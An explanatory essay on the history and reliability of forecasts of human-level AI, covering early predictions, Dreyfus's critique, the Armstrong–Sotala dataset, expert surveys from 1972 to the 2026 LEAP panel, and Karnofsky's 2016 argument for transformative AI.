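A careful reader in the 1960s could have found good reasons for doubt. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that computers were unusually bad at pattern recognition, judgment and insight. He suspected that such problems might need a new type of computer, in which no single component had a simple, describable function. The neural networks that eventually handled these problems fit that description fairly well. At the same discussion, McCarthy told John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that his picture of computing was out of date. Pierce answered "Will I live so long?" when Minsky offered to bet that a computer of the day, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person.

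The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote the most substantial critique, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, in 1965 and expanded it into the book *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972. He argued that the programs of the time followed explicit rules step by step, while people rely on a sense of what matters that they cannot fully spell out. A strong chess player, for instance, notices which part of the board is important before working through any moves. AI researchers hardly responded, and those who did often misrepresented him. Muehlhauser judged the critique largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons, though he had expected it to be poor.

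Muehlhauser also tried to imagine what he would have believed at the time. After fewer than 15 hours of study, mostly spent talking to optimists such as Simon and Minsky, he might well have accepted their dates, but after more than 40 hours he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce. He admits that he reads Dreyfus knowing how the next fifty years went.

Dreyfus often wrote that a "digital computer" could not do something when he meant a computer running the rule-based programs of his day. His arguments explain why those programs failed, but they apply much less to a network that learns from examples and has no explicit rules. People who cited the failures of the 1960s against deep learning needed to show that the new method shared the old weakness, as Marcus and Mitchell tried to do, rather than just list old predictions.

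### The survey of 1972

The famous quotations come from a few confident people, and a poll gives a better idea of what the wider field thought. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) reported a poll in which 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI estimated when computing systems would show intelligence at adult human level. According to Muehlhauser, 27% answered within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. Michie thought that there was no objective basis for such forecasts and that he could only record opinions.

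The first group had been proved wrong by 1992. The second group's deadline passed in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, which did not match an adult human in every area. So nearly three fifths of the experts gave dates that were too early. Nobody can yet say that the remaining 42% were wrong. Whether the AI of 2026 already proves them right depends on how "adult human level" is defined for systems that can prove open theorems but cannot do every job.

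These answers were not especially optimistic. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace 2015) notes that the median answer was fifty years, longer than in almost all later surveys, where it was usually thirty to forty. The poll seems to have offered only about five options, so some people who meant thirty-five years may have chosen fifty. Researchers also had reasons to sound modest in 1972. Michie and nine others, who met in Italy that June, claimed that it was "too early" to speculate about AI's effects on society. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a history of the meeting, calls the claim disingenuous and attributes it partly to fears about funding.

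Public statements were much bolder. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* lists six predictions from before 1980, all of which put human-level AI less than thirty years away. In the same collection, people who volunteered a prediction tended to give dates about a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys. Someone who judges the field by its public statements will therefore overestimate its optimism.

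### Ninety-five predictions and a misread column

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, studied 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave or implied a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. The years varied widely, with gaps of fifty years common among the experts. Of the 62 predictions labelled as expert, 21 (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 labelled as non-expert (39%). Fifteen predictions had already failed, and they had a similar spread. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than amateurs, and that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors as the failed ones. They rejected the idea that predictors expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of the 55 testable predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

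Armstrong and Sotala also had theoretical reasons to distrust experts' predictions about AI. People learn to judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right, and someone who predicts human-level AI gets no such feedback. If AI needs new ideas as well as hard work, its arrival is even harder to predict. They compared the problem to major ones in mathematics, such as the Riemann hypothesis, where mathematicians seldom try to predict when a solution will come.

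The comparison of experts with amateurs rested on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traced it to a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Brooks, Kurzweil and Good, among others, appeared in both groups. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them, the groups did differ, and people who worked specifically on AGI were the most optimistic. Of their predictions, 54% put AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else.

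Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but stood by the broader conclusion that experts predict AI badly. Experts still contradicted each other, many of their predictions had failed, and there were psychological reasons to think that skill in predicting AI is hard to acquire.

The comparison with failed predictions is also flawed, as AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains. Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and another in thirty. By the end of 2010, with no AI, all three predictions from 1980 have failed, along with two from 1990 and one from 2000. These six failures include three ten-year predictions but only one thirty-year prediction, even though people predicted the same three intervals each time. Short predictions fail first,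 so failed predictions should tend to be shorter than predictions as a whole. If the two groups look the same, recent predictions must differ from old ones, which is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

AI Impacts compared predictions made before and after 2000 and found that both groups put AI about equally far in the future, which fits the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. This pattern can be rational. Someone who thinks AI has the same chance of arriving in any given year should expect the same wait after every year without it, just as a gambler trying to roll a six has the same expected wait after every failed roll. Later forecasters built models to estimate how much years of failure should lower that chance.

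The collection was also narrow. AI Impacts removed duplicates and other faulty entries, which left 65 predictions. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of these came from one of three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, or a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. He thought nobody should draw strong conclusions from them. The median predicted date was 2030, which was still in the future in December 2026.

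### How much a false alarm should count

If researchers are prone to enthusiasm, how much evidence do their predictions still provide? Suppose that, before hearing what researchers think, someone gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years. Suppose also that researchers say "soon" 80% of the time when it is that close and 40% of the time when it is not.

In 1,000 such cases AI is near in 100, and researchers say so in 80 of them. It is not near in the other 900, but they say "soon" in 360 of those as well. They therefore say "soon" 440 times and are right 80 times, or about 18%. Hearing them should nearly double the person's estimate, even though they are wrong more than four times out of five when they say it. As false alarms become more common, the effect shrinks:

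| How often researchers say "soon" when it is false | Chance that AI is near, once they have said "soon" |
|---|---|
| 20% | 31% |
| 40% | 18% |
| 60% | 13% |
| 80% | 10% |

If researchers say "soon" 80% of the time whether or not advanced AI is near, their predictions are not evidence either way, and the estimate that it is near stays at 10%. The estimate would drop below 10% only if they said "soon" more often when it was false than when it was true. A terrible record of predictions is therefore a reason to ignore what researchers say, but a skeptic needs other evidence to conclude that AI is centuries away.

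In the 1972 poll, 27% of the experts said human-level AI would arrive within twenty years, and it did not, which suggests a false-alarm rate of roughly 27%. With that rate in place of 40%, the person's estimate rises from 10% to about 25%. Using public statements instead of the poll would give a much higher false-alarm rate and so a smaller rise. The 80% is only an assumption, because by the 2010s nobody had seen what researchers say when human-level AI is near. Ten researchers' predictions would also not count for ten times as much as one if the same result had excited them all.

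Earlier failures were a reason to discount researchers' enthusiasm, but people could look at the falling error rates on ImageNet, or at AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol, without relying on it. Herbert Simon also had real results, however, and he misjudged how much progress would follow from programs that proved theorems and played checkers.

### Scoring the forecasts, including the pessimistic ones

Knowing how often long-range forecasts are right in general would help answer this question. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for the track record of forecasts made at least ten years ahead but learned little from it. Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. For example, a 1964 forecast was that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is hard to say whether a chess program would count. A 1980 forecast that the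 world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is much easier to check.

Even clear forecasts seldom came with probabilities, which are needed to judge a forecaster's record. Being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed to be 50% sure, but a bad one for someone who claimed 90%. There was usually no simple method whose forecasts could serve as a comparison, so nobody could tell whether the questions had been hard or easy. Most forecasting exercises also had no plan to check the answers, which gave forecasters little reason to try hard. The best evidence came from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, but when he published his main results in 2005, only a few of his ten-year forecasts had come due. Muehlhauser observed that people who think long-range forecasting works cite forecasts that look prescient, while those who doubt it cite forecasts that failed badly.

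The old AI predictions have the same faults. Minsky's "substantially solved" is much harder to check than Simon's date for chess or even Good's ranges, and McCarthy's range of four to four hundred years was so wide that it could hardly be wrong.

Advocates could also reply that anyone who counts failed optimistic predictions should count failed pessimistic ones too, as Yudkowsky did by citing Wilbur Wright and Fermi. Pessimists about AI have also been wrong. In a 1961 book, the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that translation needs intuition, which computers cannot have, and that Gödel's theorem on the limits of formal proof rules out machine intelligence. Computers now translate fluently, and Muehlhauser found the book so unpersuasive that he stopped reading after four chapters.

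Such cases are harder to find, partly because skeptics in the early years had less reason to write down their forecasts. People who collect predictions can also miss them. Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass for a human in conversation (the Turing test) before the end of 2029. AI Impacts (2015) noticed that it had included Kurzweil's side of the bet in its collection of predictions but not Kapor's.

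The record also favours pessimists because their predictions take longer to fail. A prediction that AI would arrive by 1978 had failed by 1979, but a prediction that it is centuries away can fail only once AI arrives. Any 2012 list of failed dates for human-level AI could therefore include only optimistic predictions. Pessimistic claims about particular skills can fail sooner, and by 2026 many such claims about translation, conversation and common-sense questions had failed.

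## What did surveys of AI researchers show?

People who volunteer predictions about AI tend to be more optimistic than people who answer surveys, so surveys are a better guide to what the whole field expected. But the answers depended heavily on whom the organisers asked and how they worded the question.

### Polls before 2014

In 2006, participants at a Dartmouth College conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary answered survey questions. Müller and Bostrom later got some of the unpublished results from the organisers. One question was about the earliest date at which machines could simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and another 50 chose "never".

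People at smaller meetings gave much earlier dates. In 2009 Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel surveyed 21 participants at a conference on AGI, who saw an even chance of AI doing Nobel-level research by 2045. In 2011 Sandberg and Bostrom collected 35 replies at another conference, and the median date for an even chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2050. The target in the Dartmouth question was harder to reach, since a machine might do most jobs well without reproducing every aspect of human intelligence. The audiences also differed, because people who think AGI is impossible rarely go to conferences on it.

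To get a broader sample, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups in 2012 and 2013 for the years by which respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, using their own weaker definition. Of the 549 people they asked, 170 (31%) replied.

| Group | Replies | Median year for an even chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 |
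| Participants in two AGI conferences in 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 |

The combined medians in Müller and Bostrom's survey were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. However, people from the AGI conferences supplied 42% of the replies, and their median for a 50% chance, also 2040, was the earliest of the four groups. The other three groups' medians were 2048 or 2050, so the range in the survey's summary, "2040-2050", describes the results better than 2040 does.

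The averages also leave out everyone who ticked "never", which was 4% of respondents when asked about a 50% chance of HLMI and 16.5% when asked about a 90% chance. The 2075 date is therefore based only on respondents who thought HLMI would eventually reach a 90% chance.

### Etzioni against Dafoe and Russell

Bostrom used these results in *Superintelligence*, and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, objected. In March 2016 the main professional association for AI research, AAAI, sent a survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, researchers it had honoured for sustained contributions to the field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, it had a single question. It gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when the Fellows thought "we will achieve" it. Eighty of them replied (41%):

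- In the next 10 years: 0%
- In the next 10 to 25 years: 7.5%
- In more than 25 years: 67.5%
- Never: 25%

Etzioni published the results that September in *MIT Technology Review*. He argued that anything more than 25 years away was "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and by that standard 92.5% of the Fellows agreed with him. According to the article's subtitle, few of the people who should really know believed AI was a threat to humanity. He also complained that gloomy predictions often left out benefits such as fewer medical errors and car accidents.

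Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell was one of the best-known people warning about the risk, yet in Etzioni's survey he had answered "more than 25 years" when asked when superintelligence would arrive. Bostrom also expected later dates than his survey's medians, and had written that his argument did not require a breakthrough to be close.

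Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni had not asked respondents about a threat, while Müller and Bostrom had. More than half of the most cited authors who replied to Müller and Bostrom gave at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level machine intelligence would be bad or extremely bad. Dafoe and Russell also saw no conflict between the two surveys on timing. More than half of Müller and Bostrom's respondents thought it would take more than 25 years for the chance of human-level AI to reach 50%, so most experts could be expected to put superintelligence more than 25 years away too. They wrote that Etzioni's headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligent AI was inevitable.

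They thought the real mistake was the 25-year horizon, because by that logic people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They compared Etzioni's complaint about neglected benefits to telling engineers who study nuclear meltdowns that they have forgotten about cheap electricity.

Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016 but did not defend the 25-year horizon. He apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI Fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said that he and his critics agreed that claims about AI risk should rest on data, which his survey had supplied, and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He wrote that they still differed on many details, but that "time will tell".

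Dafoe and Russell interpreted the answers better than Etzioni did. A Fellow who saw a 30% chance of superintelligence by 2041 would have ticked "more than 25 years", and so would one who expected it in the year 2500. These two Fellows would have very different reasons to prepare, but Etzioni's question could not distinguish them. Dafoe and Russell's alternative headline was also too strong, because expecting superintelligence eventually is different from thinking it inevitable. Etzioni's survey did show that almost no senior researchers thought superintelligence was imminent in 2016, since none of the 80 Fellows expected it within ten years.

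### Asking thousands of conference authors

From 2016 on, several teams surveyed people who had published at the leading machine-learning conferences. Their samples were much larger and more representative of working researchers than the earlier samples of conference audiences and Fellows. The teams also defined HLMI more strictly than Müller and Bostrom had.

| Survey | Replies | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of full automation of labor |
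|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2019 | 296 | 2060 | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, showing how the probability rises over time, and then averaged the curves. The date for an even chance is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%. The 2019 team used a slightly different method, and applying it to the 2016 answers moved that date from 2061 to 2058.

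For the 2019 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress*, Baobao Zhang and colleagues wrote to 2,652 authors, of whom 524 (20%) replied. Only 296 responses were usable, mostly because the other respondents had skipped the forecasting questions. The survey defined HLMI less demandingly than the 2016 survey had, yet the forecast was no earlier. Either researchers had grown more pessimistic about AI in those three years, or many of them answered from a general sense of when "human-level AI" would come and paid little attention to the definition.

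Zhang's team also resurveyed the people who had answered in 2016, and matched 49 of them to their earlier replies. This group had seen three more years of progress, including big advances in language models, but its date for an even chance of HLMI moved later, from 2062 to 2076. The group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. Researchers became more optimistic about some specific tasks. For example, their date for an even chance that AI would write a *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034.

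The main forecast hardly moved for six years. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the forecast date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier and the date for full automation of labor moved forty-eight years earlier. Grace and colleagues had also widened the sample from two publication venues to six, but researchers from the four new venues gave similar answers, so the wider sample does not explain the shift.

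Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, researchers moved 21 earlier and 11 later, for an average change of one year earlier. Compared with 2016, they had moved 15 of 18 tasks later. It is hard to see why someone would bring "every task" forward by thirteen years but a typical single task by only one. Perhaps ChatGPT changed researchers' general impression of how close AI was more than it changed their views on folding laundry or playing StarCraft.

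### Years or probabilities

The organisers asked about HLMI in two ways. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% or 90%. The other half estimated the chance that HLMI would exist in, for example, 10, 20 or 40 years. Someone with a settled view should give consistent answers to both questions.

The two halves of the respondents disagreed every time. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports that researchers asked when there would be an even chance of HLMI gave a median answer of 40 years, while those asked for the chance of HLMI in 40 years gave a median of 30%. In 2023 the answers to the fixed-probability question put an even chance 17 years away (roughly 2040), and the answers to the fixed-year question put it 34 years away (roughly 2057). The published date of 2047 comes from combining the two, and nobody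 knows which is closer to what researchers believe.

Müller and Bostrom had asked only fixed-probability questions, which produce earlier dates for AI. Their results are therefore comparable only with the fixed-probability answers from later surveys. In the 2016 survey, those answers gave a date of 2057, later than in any earlier survey AI Impacts knew of, despite several years of fast progress in deep learning. AI Impacts thought the stricter definition of HLMI explained part of the later date.

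The 2016 answers about jobs were even stranger. Respondents who had first considered particular occupations gave a median chance of 0.01% that machines could do all of them within 20 years. Those asked directly about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better than people, gave 10%, a thousand times as much. Researchers also gave an even chance of HLMI within 40 years, but of automating their own job, AI researcher, within 50. These two answers contradict each other, because HLMI would include doing AI research better than people.

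Such contradictions suggest that many respondents made up their forecasts on the spot. Müller and Bostrom had kept their questionnaire short to get more replies. Grace and colleagues wrote that their respondents, though experts in AI research, might lack skill in forecasting. The respondents also knew little about one another's views. More than half of those asked in 2016 guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, but the forecasts varied enormously.

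A change in forecasts over time is more trustworthy than any single date if the question stays the same. Even the longer of the two 2023 estimates, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years. So researchers' forecasts did move closer in 2023, though nobody can say exactly what date they expected.

### Who replied

The organisers of the 2023 survey invited 18,459 authors with working email addresses, offered each $50, and got replies from 15%, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). If researchers who were excited or alarmed about AI were more likely to reply, the forecast dates would be too early.

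Grace and colleagues looked for this kind of bias and found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates, but senior researchers replied less often. Those with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to reply as the average author, although seniority made little difference to how likely respondents thought an extremely bad outcome was. Such a check can cover only traits known for everyone on the list, such as citations, and the opinions of the 85% who did not reply are unknown.

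Forecasts varied more with where researchers had studied. In 2016, those with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years on average, and those with one from North America in 74. The surveys of 2019, 2022 and 2023 showed a difference in the same direction. Nobody has a good explanation for it. A change in where a conference's researchers studied can therefore shift a survey's overall forecast by years, even if nobody changes their mind about AI.

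### The median and the 10% point

Skeptics and advocates could both quote these surveys accurately. In 2013, skeptics could point out that experts did not expect HLMI until the 2040s, and advocates could point out that the same experts gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2022. Ten years later, the corresponding dates were 2047 and 2027.

They disagreed about how likely something must be before people prepare for it. The median may be the right number for choosing a career or a product to invest in, since a plan that succeeds only one time in ten is usually a bad plan. But a 10% chance is high when the outcome is a disaster, and few people would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. Etzioni's 25-year horizon amounted to using the median for both purposes.

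In the later surveys, Grace and colleagues averaged all the respondents' probability curves, so a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 does not mean that the typical researcher gave 10%. The average would also be 10% if nine researchers gave no chance and a tenth was certain. Individual forecasts varied widely, so a minority who expected HLMI very soon probably accounted for much of that early probability. An advocate could still argue that it would be reckless to ignore this minority when nobody knows which experts are right, but that is a different claim from saying that experts in general see a 10% chance.

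### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, tried to fix several of these problems with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025. Each month the panel answers new questions and explains its reasoning in writing, and the Institute can later score many of the forecasts. The panel started with 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Only 76 of the experts were in the computer science group, so LEAP is less a survey of AI researchers than the earlier ones were. This seems to have mattered little, because the four groups of experts gave much the same forecasts.

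Individual experts still disagreed widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. The most optimistic quarter gave 81% or more, and the least optimistic quarter gave 30% or less.

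One of the first questions, which led to a dispute, described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, compresses years of research into days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The Institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, although the panelists had predicted a share of the panel and not a probability.

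A panelist who gives rapid progress a 20% chance might expect 90% of colleagues to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it does not. The panelist's best prediction of the share choosing "rapid" is then 26% (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%). Another panelist might give almost the same answer based on very different beliefs, being sure that progress will be ambiguous and that about a quarter of the panel will call it rapid. Some panelists probably also misread the question and gave their own probability of rapid progress, as at least one later admitted.

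Critics also objected to the "slow" scenario, in which AI can handle about half of all freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Panelists who expected less had no lower option, and calling so much progress "slow" may have pushed their answers upward. A researcher on the project replied that panelists only had to pick the closest match, and that some of them thought the slow scenario had already happened.

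By December 2025 the Institute had corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". It defended the design on the grounds that a forecast of the panel's vote can be scored in 2030, unlike a private opinion about "rapid progress". That is a real advantage, but the Institute could easily have asked for the private opinion as well. The 23% is a predicted share of votes and should not be quoted as a probability.

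### What the panel expected in 2026

In April and May 2026, the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that does at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile. The system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median forecast for the date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

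The date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065. That is later than the 2023 survey's date of 2047, although LEAP's definition leaves out physical work and should be easier to meet.

The superforecasters, who are generally more cautious about AI, gave the same 80% and a slightly earlier date, 2047. In the Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given only about a 20% chance that Bostrom would judge AGI to exist by 2050, while experts had given about 45%. By 2026 the gap had closed, mainly because the superforecasters had changed their forecasts.

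Experts also rated how much AI would matter by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, they gave a 35% chance that AI would be a technology of the century, like electricity, and another 35% chance that it would matter even more, as much as agriculture or even the rise of humans. The second figure is close to a forecast of transformative AI, and it is higher than the roughly 20% chance given for AGI by 2039. The two forecasts can be consistent if AI can transform the world without first matching professionals in every office job. But the 35% is an average and the 20% comes from medians, so a minority with very high expectations may account for much of the difference.

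One of the survey's shorter-term forecasts nearly came true while the survey was still open. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% success. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

### Newer surveys

Grace ran the large survey of conference authors for a fourth time in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods still described the results as "coming soon". In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. So 2047, the year people quote most often for what AI researchers expect, comes from a survey that predates almost all of the progress that made the question urgent.

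Smaller and less representative groups have given much earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a forecasting exercise in which participants in 2025 gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. They had chosen to join a project known for expecting such AI soon, but their forecasts of that year's benchmark scores were about right.

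People who work at an AI company are also more optimistic about AI than the public. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of staff at Anthropic expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with only 5% of American workers. The staff see new models first, which is a reason to listen to them, but they also chose to work at a company that expects AI to be very powerful, and they profit if others believe it.

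Researchers' views on the pace of AI development have also shifted. In 2023, 35% of those asked said that slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

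## Why did some people already treat AI as the central technology in 2016?

The fullest case for advanced AI before large language models was a May 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. It hardly relied on surveys, though they were the obvious place to look for an estimate of when advanced AI would arrive. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly but not highly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would also find a chance of 10% or more, and highly confident that it would find a chance of 1% or more.

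He gave two figures to distinguish how likely he thought the event was from how firmly he held that estimate. A person might give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads and an unfamiliar football team a 50% chance of winning its next match, but a few minutes of reading could change only the estimate about the team. Karnofsky thought more research might bring his figure below 10%, but was unlikely to bring it below 1%. He also wrote that there was "no solid basis" for such an estimate and that trying to make one might be futile. In a companion essay, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that transformative AI was also "quite plausibly more than 100 years away".

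### What surveys and hardware could tell

Karnofsky thought the most useful survey answers came from the highly cited authors Müller and Bostrom had asked. Their median year for a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2024 and their mean was 2034, both within his 20 years. But he suspected that they had given their answers little thought. He also saw a risk that enthusiasts were more likely to reply, which would make the dates too early. On the other hand, the dates could be too late, because people who extrapolate from past progress may overlook how fast the field is growing. One prominent researcher had said that industry had probably invested more in AI in the previous five years than governments had since the 1950s. An average also gives no extra weight to the few people working on a very general method, even if theirs is the one that will succeed.

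Many forecasters had looked at hardware instead. Grace's *How AI timelines are estimated* (2015) found that about half of the analyses she could collect did so, usually by estimating how much computation a brain does and when that much would become affordable. Karnofsky concluded from a review of this work, Muehlhauser's *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (2015), that affordable computers might already match the brain's processing power and, if not, had a reasonable chance of doing so within 20 years. But as Paul Allen had pointed out, a computer as powerful as a brain still needs the right software. The surveys and the hardware trends were consistent with a 10% chance, but Karnofsky did not think they could establish it.

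### Many methods or a few

Karnofsky's own argument was about how many separate inventions advanced AI would need. He distinguished intellectual functions, such as studying physics or writing a memo, from the algorithms that perform them, which are the exact steps a brain or computer applies to raw data.

Each function of the brain may need its own algorithm. Researchers building a machine scientist would then have to invent separate methods for reading papers, spotting important questions and designing experiments, one by one. Alternatively, the brain may reuse a few algorithms, with slight changes, to produce results that look different. In that case, a few inventions could bring rapid progress on almost everything at once.

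Many of the people he spoke to seemed to assume that AI would need many different methods. He thought neither neuroscience nor AI research had settled whether it would, though he granted that most past progress had come from specialised methods. The main evidence that a few general methods might be enough was deep learning, a single technique that had improved several fields that used to have their own techniques. In speech recognition, the error rate on a standard set of recordings fell from about 24% to 16% in 2011, when researchers switched to deep networks, and to about 8% by 2015. In 2015, a single design from DeepMind learned to play many Atari video games about as well as people do, without any tuning for particular games. Researchers were also starting to use deep learning to describe pictures, translate phrases and answer questions, though seldom at a human level.

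This evidence was weaker than it may sound. As Karnofsky noted, DeepMind trained a separate copy of its program for each Atari game, so no single program could play all the games that the method could learn. The problems of recognising photographs, spoken words and promising Go positions are also rather similar, so deep learning could have been excellent at all of them and still useless for planning an experiment. Karnofsky acknowledged that researchers had found it hard to build logical reasoning into such systems. He claimed only a "live possibility" that deep learning, with perhaps one to three more breakthroughs of similar generality, would be enough for transformative AI.

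### The list of open problems

To judge how much was still missing, Karnofsky consulted three young researchers: Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who worked at Google, and Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student at Stanford. They and three others were writing a list of "core open problems", kinds of human reasoning that nobody had yet reproduced in a machine. They also discussed what research might solve each problem.

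The list of unsolved problems was not clearly long. Several of them seemed like they might share a solution, and further work on deep learning might solve many of them. None clearly required decades of trial and error, a large number of major breakthroughs or a better understanding of the brain. Karnofsky contrasted this with growing meat from stem cells, which had several known difficult steps, some of them slow because of long experiments and regulation. Taken together, the researchers' own estimates pointed to a chance of 10% or more.

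The discussions also corrected his sense of what was hard. Coming up with new ideas had seemed mysterious and very human to him, but his advisers thought, as he understood them, that creativity stops being a major challenge once a system has a good model of the problem and a way to evaluate solutions. AI's later success in mathematics, where a program can check a proof, fits this view well.

But failing to find an obstacle is weaker evidence than finding a way to build advanced AI. Researchers can list only the problems they have noticed, and Karnofsky thought it highly possible that they had missed many. Herbert Simon probably saw no clear obstacle in 1957 either. The six researchers did name one problem, unsupervised learning, that might slow the field dramatically. Andrew Ng had pointed to the same gap.

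### Did the claim need extraordinary evidence?

Karnofsky accepted that, because a new industrial revolution would be such an extreme event, predicting one carried a "reasonably high" burden of argument, but not an overwhelming one. He pointed out that two changes of this size, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, had happened in the past 10,000 years, the second in the past 300. Each had sped up innovation and so arguably made another more likely.

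How much this helps depends on the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the chance of a new one. Counting two revolutions in 10,000 years gives a chance of about 0.4% for any 20-year period, while counting one in 300 years gives nearly 7%. But a period chosen because it contains a revolution will always make revolutions look common.

Karnofsky also replied that hardly anyone he met thought transformative AI very unlikely within the next few centuries, and that the survey of highly cited authors implied a 90% chance well within 200 years. If that 90% is spread evenly over 200 years, each 20-year period gets 9%. Anyone who accepts the 90% but puts the next 20 years far below 10% therefore needs a reason to expect AI late in the period. Skeptics' reason was that too much remained to be invented, and the list of open problems was an attempt to check this. Karnofsky had just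 called the survey unreliable, but he used it here only to support the rough claim that most experts expected such AI eventually. He discounted researchers' enthusiasm somewhat, but he did not think the false alarms of the 1960s were a reason to discount it much further.

### Was it a Pascal's mugging?

Skeptics often suspected that the case for AI depended on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous outcome. Philosophers call the extreme version Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes belief in God worthwhile. A stranger asks for $10 and promises to save a huge number of lives by magic. If the victim thinks the chance of this is one in a trillion, the stranger promises to save a quadrillion people, and the $10 would then save 1,000 lives on average. However low the victim's estimate, the stranger can promise enough lives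 to make handing over the $10 seem worthwhile. Nick Szabo objected in *Beware Pascal's Scams* that the low probabilities in such arguments usually reflect a lack of information, so calculating with them is misleading.

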